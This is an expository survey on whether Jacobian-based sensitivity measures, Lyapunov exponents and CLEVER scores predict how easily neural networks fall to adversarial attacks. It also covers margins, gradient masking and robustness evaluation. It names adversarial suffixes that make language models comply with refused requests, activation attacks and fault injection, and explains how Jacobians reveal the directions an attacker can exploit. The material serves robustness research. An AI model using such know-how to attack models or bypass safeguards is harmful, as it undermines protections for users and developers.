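# Internal sensitivity as a predictor of how easily neural networks are attacked

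## What is measured, and what a prediction would require

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. A small change to the input of one layer can grow or shrink by the time it leaves the last. Researchers began to connect this with security around 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too faint to see could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Szegedy's group also offered a first explanation. They treated the network as a chain of operators, calculated an upper limit on how much the chain could enlarge a change, and found that the limit was very large.

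Plausibly, the networks that amplify small changes most are the easiest to attack. But this conjecture is vague, because there are several ways to measure amplification, and they can rank the same two networks differently by sensitivity.

### Networks and the ways to attack them

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Its outputs are called activations. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each token (a word or a fragment of one) has a vector of activations called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, so earlier contents remain unless a later layer cancels them. The network's final outputs are scores called logits, one for each label an image classifier can assign or each token a language model can produce next. The softmax function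 turns the logits into probabilities.

A perturbation is a change made to an input, an activation or a weight to see its effect. The perturbation's gain is the size of the resulting change divided by the size of the perturbation itself.

Attackers can reach all three places. The faint change to a photograph is an attack on the input. The closest equivalent for language models is the adversarial suffix, a string found by optimisation and added to a request to make the model answer when it would otherwise refuse. An activation-level attack changes the model's internal activations directly during a run, so the attacker needs control over the software running the model. Fault injection deliberately corrupts stored weights or computed values, usually by flipping bits, so the attacker needs a way to disturb the hardware. For any of these attacks, the attack success rate is the share of attempts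 that achieve the attacker's aim.

### Gain through a stack of layers

Very close to a given input, a network behaves almost like a linear map. The Jacobian is the matrix of that map: it holds the derivatives that give, to first order, how every output responds to every input. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of the Jacobians of the single layers:

J = J_L · … · J₂ · J₁

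Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, write each factor of the Jacobian for a plain fully connected network as a weight matrix multiplied by a diagonal matrix of slopes of the nonlinear function. A transformer's factors look different because of the residual stream. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give each block's Jacobian as I + J_F, where J_F is the Jacobian of the block's own computation and the identity matrix I represents the copy of the input that the stream carries past it. A perturbation therefore reaches the next block even if the current block's computation does not respond to it.

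A matrix stretches some directions more than others. Its singular directions are perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the gains along them. The largest singular value, σ₁, is the worst-case gain, which is the largest factor by which an infinitesimal perturbation at that input can grow.

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent restates the worst-case gain as an average growth rate per layer:

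λ = (ln σ₁) / L

If the worst perturbation grows by a factor of 1.1 in each of 32 layers, the total gain is 1.1³², about 21, and the exponent is ln 1.1, about 0.095. If it shrinks to 0.9 of its size in every layer, the total gain is about 0.034 and the exponent is about −0.105. The exponent comes from the study of chaotic systems, where it is a limit over infinite time. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the finite-time version applies to transformers, because they have finitely many layers.

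For a network of fixed depth, the exponent adds nothing to σ₁ because both rank inputs identically. Across networks of different depths, the two can give different rankings. An exponent of 0.095 means a total gain of 21 over 32 layers but roughly 446 over 64, and an attacker can use the total gain rather than the exponent.

Multiplying the worst-case gains of a network's layers gives only an upper bound on the worst-case gain of the whole network. If one layer stretches the first of two coordinates tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a worst-case gain of 10, so the product is 100. But together the two layers leave the size of every perturbation unchanged, so their actual worst-case gain is 1.

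### Random noise and the worst direction

Adding random noise to the input is simpler than computing the worst direction. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) shows why the Jacobian's Frobenius norm measures the average effect of such noise. This norm is the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. If each input coordinate receives independent noise of variance ε, the cross terms average to zero, and the expected squared change in the output is ε times the squared Frobenius norm. The expected squared length of the noise is dε, where d is the number of coordinates, so the root-mean-square gain of a random direction is the Frobenius norm divided by √d.

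This average can be far smaller than the worst-case gain, which is what matters to an attacker. For example, if there are 4,096 input directions, with one singular value of 100 and 4,095 singular values of 1, the squared singular values sum to 14,095. Dividing by 4,096 gives 3.44, and the square root is about 1.9. The worst-case gain is 100, more than fifty times that. Some papers, including Jaca and colleagues', report the figure before taking the root, which here would be 3.44. Drawing more noise samples does little to reveal the worst case, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any chosen direction. Even a gain of 50 would need a component of about one half along the most sensitive direction, which is about 32 standard deviations from the mean.

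Real models can be more lopsided than this invented one. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports an effective rank of 6.7 for the end-to-end Jacobian of Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that share the squared gain, and in the invented example it is about 20. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a similar concentration in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, but for a Jacobian averaged over many prompts. That is weaker evidence, because Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of an averaged Jacobian can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians.

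*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that random noise must be about √d times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a classifier's label, where d is the number of input dimensions, provided the boundary between the classes does not curve too sharply. A network that resists random noise may therefore still be quite easy to attack. For a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) puts the ratio at 15 or more. The 2016 paper also shows that an attacker who can search only a random subspace of m dimensions needs a perturbation √(d/m) times the minimum. If m is one hundredth of d, the perturbation must be ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible in a high-dimensional image.

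### The distance to a different answer

Even the worst-case gain does not settle how easily an answer flips, because answers differ in how much change they can absorb. The margin is how far the score of the chosen answer lies above that of its nearest rival. Write m(x) for the margin at input x and g for its gradient. For a small perturbation δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g · δ

Among perturbations of a given length, the one that points straight against g lowers the margin fastest, by |g| for each unit of length. So |g| is the gain of the margin. The answer changes when the margin reaches zero, which gives

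distance to a changed decision ≈ margin ÷ gain of the margin

When there are many possible answers, each rival answer has its own ratio, and the smallest ratio is the one that matters. The answer with the second-highest score is not necessarily the nearest in distance.

A model with a margin of 2 and a gain of 4 changes its prediction under a perturbation of size 0.5, while a model with a margin of 10 and a gain of 10 needs a perturbation of size 1.0. The second model is therefore two and a half times as sensitive as the first, yet it takes a perturbation twice as large to change its prediction.

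Gain alone has no fixed scale. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) observe in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all of a network's logits by a constant leaves every decision unchanged. This divides the gain and the margin by the same constant, so the distance to the decision boundary stays the same. Any ordinary feed-forward classifier can therefore be rescaled so that its gain never exceeds 1, without changing its accuracy or its weaknesses. Dividing logits by a temperature, as many training losses do, has the same effect. *LiST* (2026), a training method for robust classifiers, treats this division as rescaling the network's maximum gain.

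Two models can rank in opposite order depending on whether sensitivity is measured at the logits or at the probabilities. Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the probabilities, after the softmax. Suppose the two models above each choose between two classes. In the first, the probability of the chosen class moves by up to 0.42 per unit of perturbation. In the second, it moves by about 0.00045, because softmax flattens out when the margin is large. The second model is therefore less sensitive than the first by a factor of around 900 at the probabilities, even though it is more sensitive at the logits. Since the gain at the probabilities depends partly on the margin, the margin may explain much of any success that measure has as a predictor.

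The distance formula also uses the gain at the input itself, but the gain may rise on the way to the boundary. The local Lipschitz constant accounts for this because it is the largest gain anywhere within a given distance of the input. Dividing the margin by the margin's local Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound, valid up to that distance, on the size of perturbation needed to change the answer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a version that uses the constant of the whole score vector instead. For Euclidean distance, this version has a factor of √2 in the denominator, because one score can fall while another rises.

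Such guarantees take a lot of computation, and exact methods for finding the local constant work only on small networks. Sampling the gain at many nearby points takes less computation but may miss the largest gain. Multiplying the layers' worst-case gains takes the least but, for the reason given above, usually overestimates the network's gain so much that the guaranteed distance is tiny. Standard self-attention, the part of a transformer that mixes information between tokens, has no finite constant that covers all possible inputs, so a local constant is the best available for language models.

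### Gain that never reaches the decision

Much of what happens inside a network does not affect its answer. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) distinguishes hidden gain, which is measured on all of a hidden layer, from task-visible gain, the part of it that affects the decision. The distinction is drawn for a two-class network whose final step, the readout, takes a weighted sum of the hidden activations. Task-visible gain is the gain along the direction of those weights, and it cannot exceed the hidden gain.

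In a toy example from Panahi and colleagues, the hidden layer has two numbers, tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)). The readout uses only the first, whose sign determines the class, so the decision boundary is at x₁ = 0. There the hidden gain is 1.01 and the task-visible gain is 1. At x₁ = 1, the hidden gain is 2.04 but the task-visible gain is only 0.42. Someone using hidden gain to find weak spots would therefore look in the wrong place. Panahi and colleagues also prove conditions under which both gains peak at the boundary.

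In the same example, estimates of the distance to the boundary differ widely. At x₁ = 1 the score is 0.76 and the true distance is 1. Dividing the score by the hidden gain gives 0.37. Dividing by the task-visible gain, which is the correct first-order formula, gives 1.8, an overestimate, because the gain rises as the input nears the boundary. The largest task-visible gain on the way to the boundary is 1, so the input is guaranteed to be at least 0.76 from it. Only this last figure is safe to rely on, though it is about a quarter too low.

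The design of transformers creates directions of this invisible kind. Adding the same constant to every coordinate of a token's vector does not affect any computation that begins with LayerNorm, a step that recentres and rescales the vector, although the residual stream may carry the constant all the way through the network. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) therefore excludes this direction from every sensitivity measurement.

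Hidden gain is still relevant to security. Panahi and colleagues note that if the readout weights change slightly, the score's gradient can shift by as much as the size of that change times the hidden gain. A direction that is harmless now could therefore matter after a fault in the weights.

### Four claims in one sentence

According to *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026), whether an attack works depends on the size of the perturbation multiplied by the model's sensitivity at that point. To first order, this product gives the size of the change an attack can cause. The product does not include a margin, and the statement does not specify what should be compared. "Sensitivity predicts exploitability" can therefore mean four different things.

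The prediction may compare inputs within one model, claiming that attacks on inputs with higher gain need smaller perturbations or succeed more often. This is the easiest version to test fairly, since the weights stay the same and a researcher can run the same attack on thousands of inputs. If true, it would help an operator flag fragile inputs.

The prediction may be that an attacker does best to target the layers or components where perturbations grow most. This matters mainly for activation-level attacks and fault injection, where the attacker chooses where to intervene.

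The claim across models is that the model with the higher gain has the higher attack success rate. This is the claim a buyer or a regulator would care about, but it is also the hardest to test by correlation. Models differ in size, training data and safety training all at once, and a study that compares ten models has only ten data points.

The claim under intervention is that attacks fail if developers lower a model's sensitivity. This claim is causal, and none of the others implies it. Training that lowers the gain may also lower the margin, in which case robustness does not improve. A suitable measure is the defence success rate in *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that get language models to comply with forbidden requests. It is the relative fall in attack success after a defence, so a drop from 80% to 20% counts as 75%.

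Evidence that gain predicts which inputs are weakest within a model does not show that it predicts which models are easier to attack. Two models may each be weakest at their own high-gain inputs while the model with the higher overall gain is harder to attack, as with the margins of 2 and 10. Novak and colleagues tested the two levels separately, comparing thousands of networks with one another and then individual test images within a network. However, they were predicting ordinary test errors, and they stated that measuring average-case sensitivity is different from studying adversarial attacks.

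### What can mislead a comparison

The margin is the most obvious confounder. A study that finds high gain at easily attacked inputs should check whether the margin alone predicts which inputs are easily attacked, because the margin, unlike a Jacobian, is available from a single run of the model. If gain adds nothing once the margin is known, it appeared predictive only because it correlates with the margin.

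Activation scale distorts sensitivity measurements mainly inside transformers. Jaca and colleagues derive the Jacobian of RMSNorm, a relative of LayerNorm, and find that it divides a perturbation by the typical size of the activations. Doubling the activations therefore halves the perturbation's effect on whatever the block computes next. A layer with large activations will look insensitive to a perturbation of fixed size, but an attacker who can choose the size can use a larger one. One remedy, used in *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers*, is to rotate the activation vector by a fixed angle instead of adding something to it. Rotation keeps the vector's length unchanged and makes models comparable.

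The other variable in the correlation, how easily a network is attacked, depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things. The number of tries can make a large difference, since an attack that works 5% of the time on a single independent try has a more than 99% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. Many attacks also find their perturbation by following gradients, so a network with very small gradients may defeat the search without being any safer. Brau and colleagues describe a long series of defences that looked effective until someone tried a stronger or better-tuned attack.

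The last difficulty is that anything derived from a Jacobian holds only for perturbations small enough for the linear approximation. Jaca and colleagues checked this in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The perturbation's size in the middle layers scaled nearly in proportion to its initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 where exact proportionality would give 1, except at the smallest sizes, where rounding error dominated. But these perturbations were tiny changes to the vectors that represent tokens. Someone who writes an adversarial suffix replaces whole tokens, and a flipped bit can multiply a weight by many orders of magnitude. It is also unclear what "small" should mean for text. Luo and colleagues discuss counting inserted, deleted and replaced characters instead of measuring vector lengths, but a Jacobian has no direct meaning on that scale. A single margin also doesn't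 capture the attacker's goal, because it applies to one next token, while compliance with a harmful request is a property of the whole answer.

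## Lyapunov exponents and the decision boundaries of small classifiers

When a classifier has only two inputs, a researcher can compute the finite-time Lyapunov exponent across the whole input plane and plot it over the decision boundary. Storm and colleagues did this in a study they released in 2023 and published in 2024. They used plain fully connected networks with tanh activations, and varied the number of hidden layers, L, and the number of neurons per layer, N. They measured the exponent from the input to the last hidden layer, so it leaves out the output weights and measures hidden gain.

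### Before training

An untrained network's weights are random numbers, usually Gaussian with mean zero and some variance σ². If the layers are very wide, each multiplies the squared length of a small perturbation by about the same factor, χ = GNσ², where G is the average squared slope of the nonlinear function. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, give the resulting exponent as

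λ = ½ ln χ

This exponent is practically the same for every input and does not depend on the task, but it strongly affects training. With χ = 1.2, a perturbation grows about 95-fold over 50 layers. With χ = 0.8, it shrinks to about 0.4% of its size. Training adjusts the weights using gradients that pass backwards through the same matrices, so negative exponents make the adjustments tiny and large positive ones make them unstable. Practitioners therefore choose the initial variance so that GNσ² = 1, which sets the exponent to zero.

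Lesser and Chowdhury tested how much this starting point matters. They randomly gave each neuron either tanh, which damps signals as they pass through the layers, or a function called Swish, which lets them grow. In untrained networks, the exponent crossed zero when about 83% of the neurons used Swish. When they trained small networks to classify images of digits and of clothing, a mixture near that value did best, and either function alone did worse. The exponent of an untrained network can thus predict how well the whole model will learn, which is a separate question from how easily someone can attack it afterwards.

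### Ridges along the boundary

For their two-dimensional task, Storm and colleagues used 40,000 points on either side of a circular boundary, with targets of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. They trained on 90% of the points, minimised the squared error, and reached at least 98% accuracy. After training, the exponent was no longer uniform. High positive values formed ridges along the circle, with low values on both sides.

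The ridges exist because the output must change from about −1 to about +1 between neighbouring training points on opposite sides of the boundary. The network has to turn a small distance into a large one only there. As the researchers added layers, the total logarithmic gain Lλ on the ridge levelled off, because the amplification needed depends on the spacing of the points and not on the number of layers. Storm and colleagues add in their preprint that the gain levels off at a higher value when the training points are denser. More data from the same task can therefore raise the exponent on the boundary without moving the boundary.

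As networks get deeper, the contrast between ridge and background also increases, and the direction of greatest stretching becomes perpendicular to the ridge, so it points straight across the decision boundary. The second singular value shrinks exponentially with depth, which leaves nearly all of the amplification in that one direction.

Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, found similar ridges in networks that treat depth as continuous time. They used two moons, a standard test in which the network must separate two interleaved crescents of points. The ridge followed the shape of the boundary in both of the quite different designs they tried. The match was not exact, which they attributed to the final linear layer, because it helps determine the boundary but is not included in their exponent.

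### Handwritten digits and the path of an attack

Storm and colleagues then used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. Their network had 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons and classified 98.88% of the images correctly. The 784-dimensional input space can't be plotted directly, so they added a layer of two neurons just before the output, retrained only that layer and the output layer, and plotted each image using the two neurons' values as coordinates. The images fell into ten clusters, one per digit. The exponents were very small or negative at the centres of the clusters and clearly larger around the edges.

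This map is only a projection, but two comparisons that do not rely on it provide stronger evidence. Test images with higher exponents were misclassified more often and produced more uncertain predictions. The researchers measured this uncertainty by averaging the predictions of several networks with the same design but different initial weights, then taking the entropy of the average. Both findings would be expected if images with high exponents lie near a boundary. Storm and colleagues report similar results for other designs and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They do not report whether the exponent predicts errors better than the network's own confidence does.

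Storm and colleagues give less evidence about attacks. They followed one attack that changed an image of a 9 in small steps until the network classified it as a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose as the image approached the decision boundary, and fell again on the other side. The direction of greatest stretching also correlated with the direction of the attack. This fits the idea that an attack has to cross a ridge of high exponents, but the original image had a low exponent, so a low exponent does not make an input safe. They did not measure whether images with higher exponents need smaller perturbations, which would have to be true for the exponent to predict which of a model's inputs are easier to attack.

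Because the exponent falls on the far side of the boundary, an attack that continues well past it ends at an image with an unremarkable exponent, which makes the attack hard to detect from the exponent. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) criticises earlier attempts at detection more generally. It argues that an input's exponent is informative only relative to those of similar inputs, and that an input that has already been tampered with is not necessarily a better starting point for further attacks.

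### Why wide networks lose their ridges

The ridges were clearest in narrow, deep networks and gradually disappeared as Storm and colleagues added neurons to each layer. What changes is mainly the background. On the boundary, Lλ settles at a constant C_d that does not depend on width. In the middle of the input plane, far from the boundary, they found approximately

Lλ ≈ ln N − C_c L

where C_c is another constant. Doubling the width therefore doubles the background gain, while each extra layer divides it by a fixed factor. The background catches up with the ridge at a width of roughly exp(C_d + C_c L), so the width needed to erase the ridge grows exponentially with depth.

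A very wide network does not need ridges because its hidden layers map the inputs into so many dimensions that a weighted sum can separate the classes. Storm and colleagues tested this by leaving the hidden weights of a two-layer network at their random initial values and training only the output. The error fell as they widened the layers but stayed higher than that of a fully trained network. On MNIST, too, widening the layers made the exponents more uniform, and their average became positive.

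Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, reached a compatible result by measuring how much a hidden layer enlarges small volumes of input space. This magnification is the product of all the singular values, not just the largest one. In infinitely wide random networks, it depends only on the length of the input vector, so it cannot follow the boundary of most tasks. In trained networks, magnification peaked near the boundary. This held for small networks on a two-dimensional task, an MNIST network, and a 34-layer image classifier that reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the image classifier, the peak became more pronounced from the first block of layers to the last.

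The results for the image networks come mostly from straight lines and triangles between a few example images, which cover a very small part of the input space. A product of hundreds of singular values may also rise even if the largest one does not. Still, the results make it harder to dismiss the ridges as a peculiarity of narrow tanh networks.

### From probabilities to logits

These experiments do not show when a ridge must appear. Panahi and colleagues worked this out in September 2026 for classes simple enough to allow exact formulas. They start with two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation s, with centres a distance D apart. The best possible boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. Let r be an input's signed distance from this surface, and let α = D/s². The theory assumes that training has found the best possible solution for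 unlimited data.

The optimal network assigns the second class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−αr)). Differentiating this gives the gain from the input to the probability:

gain = (α/4) sech²(αr/2)

Since sech² is largest at zero, the gain and the exponent are highest exactly on the boundary. The direction of greatest stretching is perpendicular to the boundary. Panahi and colleagues checked the formula on a network with four hidden neurons, trained on 20,000 samples from two such classes with α = 2. The gain peaked at 0.507, compared with a theoretical value of 0.5.

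The same gain can be written as αp(1 − p), where α is the same for every input, so the gain varies only with the probability p. Ranking inputs by their exponent is therefore the same as ranking them by how unsure the network is, and in this case the ridge adds little information beyond the probability.

One step earlier, at the logit, the result depends on the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. The best logit under this loss is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes. For a Gaussian cloud, the log-density at x contains the squared distance from x to the centre. Subtracting one class's log-density from the other's cancels the squared terms in x, because both clouds have the same spread, and what remains is a straight line:

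logit = αr

Its slope is α everywhere. The exponent is therefore constant over the whole input space and contains no trace of the boundary.

If training instead minimises the squared error against targets of +1 and −1, the best logit is the expected target, 2p − 1, which equals tanh(αr/2). This curve flattens away from the boundary, so its gain, (α/2) sech²(αr/2), has a ridge along the boundary. The table gives the values for α = 2.

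| Distance from boundary | Probability of the likelier class | Gain at the probability | Logit gain, squared error | Logit gain, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.035 | 0.071 | 2.00 |

The networks produced by the two training methods give every input the same label and the same distance from the boundary, so an attacker would need exactly the same perturbations against either. Yet one network has a pronounced ridge at the logit and the other has none. For the cross-entropy network, the distance to the boundary is exactly the margin divided by the gain. Since the gain is constant, the margin alone correctly ranks the inputs by distance.

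Storm and colleagues trained their two-dimensional networks with squared error, so their ridges are consistent with this theory. But they measured at the last hidden layer, and the theorem applies only to the logits.

### When the boundary is a minimum

With three classes, even the ridge at the probabilities can turn into a valley. Panahi and colleagues place the centres of three equal Gaussian clouds at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between two classes, each of those classes has probability a, and the third has probability 1 − 2a, where a lies between 1/3 and 1/2. The value of a is close to 1/3 near the middle of the triangle and approaches 1/2 far from the third class.

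They prove that the exponent has a local maximum on the boundary only where a is above (√57 − 3)/12, or about 0.379. Below that value, the exponent has a local minimum there along a path that crosses the boundary at a right angle. Equivalently, the minimum appears wherever the third class's probability is more than about 24%.

The reason lies in the softmax function. The gain is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the three class probabilities. This eigenvalue is 1/3 for a three-way tie and approaches 1/2 when two classes share nearly all the probability equally. For an input on the boundary with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, it is 0.350. A short step towards the first class changes the probabilities to about 42%, 28% and 30%, and the eigenvalue rises to 0.366 because the three probabilities are less even. A step of the same length from 45%, 45% and 10% lowers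 the eigenvalue from 0.450 to 0.436, because two classes already held most of the probability.

Panahi and colleagues found both a valley in the exponent, at a = 0.35, and a ridge, at a = 0.40, in a small trained network. The direction of greatest stretching was more dependable than its size. In theory, this direction is perpendicular to the boundary between two classes both before and after the valley becomes a ridge, so an attacker can use the Jacobian to choose which way to change an input even where the exponent is at a local minimum.

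### Hidden layers

At a hidden layer, the link to the boundary depends on the particular network. In the toy example from the previous section, the readout uses only the first of the hidden values tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)). Differentiating them gives the two gains:

task-visible gain = sech²(x₁)

hidden gain = √(sech⁴(x₁) + 4 sech⁴(2(x₁ − 1)))

On the boundary, at x₁ = 0, the second term under the root is only about 0.02, so the readout gain is 1 and the hidden gain is 1.01. At x₁ = 1, the first value has begun to flatten while the second is at its steepest, with a slope of 2, so the readout gain falls to 0.42 and the hidden gain rises to 2.04. The hidden gain peaks at about x₁ = 0.99, where the decision does not change and only about a fifth of the amplification reaches the readout.

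Panahi and colleagues constructed this example by hand, but the problem also occurred in a network they trained in the ordinary way. On the two-moons task, 924 of 4,813 test points, or 19%, had a higher hidden gain than the nearest point on the boundary. Further training to reshape the hidden gain cut the number of such points to 6, while accuracy stayed at about 97%. The other 81% are consistent with the observation by Storm, Zavatone-Veth and their colleagues that hidden gain is usually higher at the boundary, though no theorem requires it. In tanh networks, part of the explanation may be that each neuron's output stays between −1 and 1, so a steep rise cannot continue for long in one direction. Training concentrates the steep stretches where they reduce the error most.

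A high Lyapunov exponent is reasonable evidence that an input to a small classifier lies near a decision boundary. The strength of this evidence depends on where in the network the exponent is measured, the loss function used in training, and how many classes have scores close to the highest for that input.

### Comparing whole models

These findings do not carry over to comparisons between networks, partly because a trained network's average exponent may reflect little more than the training process. Storm and colleagues initialised networks of eight hidden layers with three different weight variances, which made their initial exponents mostly negative, near zero or mostly positive. After training, all three distributions centred on zero. Exponents must be positive on the ridges and low in the regions between them, and the two roughly balance.

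The average exponent of the MNIST networks rose as the layers became wider. Earlier work found that wider networks resist attacks better, and Storm and colleagues suggest that the loss of ridges may explain why, though they did not attack their own networks to test this. If they are right, networks with higher average exponents are safer, contrary to the simple conjecture. The output weights could explain the discrepancy, because a wide network may amplify perturbations strongly in its hidden layers but pass on only a small part of them.

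When Kuehn and Wöhrer penalised high exponents throughout the depth of a network, the exponents fell almost everywhere by a similar amount, but the map of predictions barely changed. The final linear layer, which the penalty did not cover, had compensated for the weaker amplification in the earlier layers.

Dividing by depth can also mislead. Kent measured a "susceptibility ratio" for image classifiers trained on photographs of food, defined as the change in the output under a gradient-based attack divided by the size of the perturbation, averaged over many inputs. The ratio was 781 for an 18-layer network and 847 for a 152-layer network of the same family. These ratios correspond to per-layer exponents of 0.37 and 0.044. The deeper network therefore looks much less sensitive, with an exponent less than one-eighth as large, although its total amplification is 8% higher.

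Kent also reports experimental evidence that this ratio is related to accuracy under attack. That makes total gain at the output a better candidate for comparing models than an exponent taken at a hidden layer. But the ratio comes from running an attack, so it partly measures the vulnerability it is supposed to predict. It also still does not include the margin.

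## Local gradient scores as predictors of robustness in vision models

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER. It estimates the local Lipschitz constant from gradients at random points around an image, then divides the margin by this estimate. Unlike Kent's susceptibility ratio, it accounts for the margin and can be computed without running an attack. The method works on full-size image classifiers, so it allowed an early test of whether local gain predicts how large a perturbation an attacker needs.

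### How CLEVER works

Take an image x₀ that the network assigns to class c, and choose a rival class j. Let g(x) be the logit of c minus the logit of j, so that g(x₀) is the margin over that rival. Let L be the local Lipschitz constant of g within a distance R of the image, which is the length of the longest gradient there. Since the margin divided by L is a lower bound on the distance to a changed answer, no perturbation shorter than

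min( g(x₀)/L, R )

can turn c into j. This is a distance below which no adversarial example (an altered input that the network mislabels) exists for that rival, provided L is correct. Adversarial examples may begin just beyond this distance or much further away. An attack supplies the opposite kind of limit, because the shortest perturbation that works can't be longer than one the attack has already found.

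The hard part is L, since nobody can check the gradient at every point around an image with thousands of pixels. CLEVER estimates it as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within the radius R, which Weng and colleagues set to 5, and compute the length of the gradient of g at each.
2. Keep only the largest of these lengths.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
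4. Fit a probability distribution with an upper limit to the maxima, and use that limit as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin by the estimate, and report R if the result is larger than R.

For a score that covers every wrong label, the procedure runs once for each rival class and keeps the smallest result.

The fourth step is needed because the largest gradient in a sample usually falls short of the true maximum. According to a theorem from extreme value theory, if the rescaled maxima of ever larger batches converge to a distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families. CLEVER uses the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper endpoint. Weng and colleagues tested the fit and, for nearly all images, could not reject it. But the fit is based only on the sampled gradients, so it may miss a very small region with a steep gradient.

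An older method estimates L from the slopes between pairs of random points, and it did much worse. For one convolutional network trained on MNIST, it gave a safe distance of 9.6, but an attack succeeded at an average distance of 2.0. The slope between two random points measures the gain in a random direction, which in 784 dimensions is usually far below the worst-case gain. CLEVER also chooses its points at random, but it computes the full gradient at each point, which gives the worst direction there.

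### Agreement with attacks

Weng and colleagues compared the score with two attacks on eleven networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The stronger attack for Euclidean distance was the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so the comparison is based on the size of the perturbations they found. The table gives averages for the three ImageNet networks, for attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label.

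| Network | Distance found by CW attack | CLEVER score | Images whose score exceeds the attack's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

The last column counts cases where the score was definitely wrong because the attack found an adversarial example inside the supposedly safe distance. The highest rate for an ImageNet network was 25%, again for Inception-v3, though Weng and colleagues found that the score was usually only slightly too high. Some small networks had larger errors. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score against the runner-up class was 0.599, more than twice the 0.262 that the attack needed.

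The scores are the right order of magnitude, but they rank networks poorly. The perturbations needed to fool the three ImageNet networks were within 9% of one another, while the scores differ by more than half, and the network that needed the largest perturbation had the lowest score. Among four MNIST networks, when any wrong label counted as a successful attack, the plain convolutional network was the second hardest to attack but had the lowest score. The scores ranked the CIFAR-10 networks better, with only the top two in the wrong order.

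CLEVER did somewhat better at predicting the effect of a defence. Weng and colleagues applied two defences to each of the convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In three of the four cases, the score and the attack's distance moved in the same direction. In the fourth, capping the activations of the MNIST network raised the score from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered the distance from 1.50 to 1.34.

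A follow-up by the same group, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, tried to tighten the bound by including curvature. If b is the length of the gradient at the image itself and a is the largest curvature nearby, then

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − b|δ| − ½a|δ|²

and the safe distance is where the right-hand side reaches zero. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the original scores averaged between 0.024 and 0.057, depending on the target class, and the new ones between 0.026 and 0.051. The CW attack needed 0.101 to 0.310, so curvature did little to close the gap.

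### Gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised a more basic objection. A network has gradient masking if its gradients are useless to an attacker, for example because they are tiny or noisy or point the wrong way, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Defences at the time often masked gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on gradient masking.

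Goodfellow's example places a staircase function in front of an ordinary, undefended network:

h(x) = ceil(255x)/255

This staircase function rounds each pixel value up to the next of 256 levels. Ordinary image files already store pixels at 256 levels, so the network labels them exactly as before and is practically as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on a jump. Every gradient in CLEVER's sample is therefore zero, and the network appears perfectly robust.

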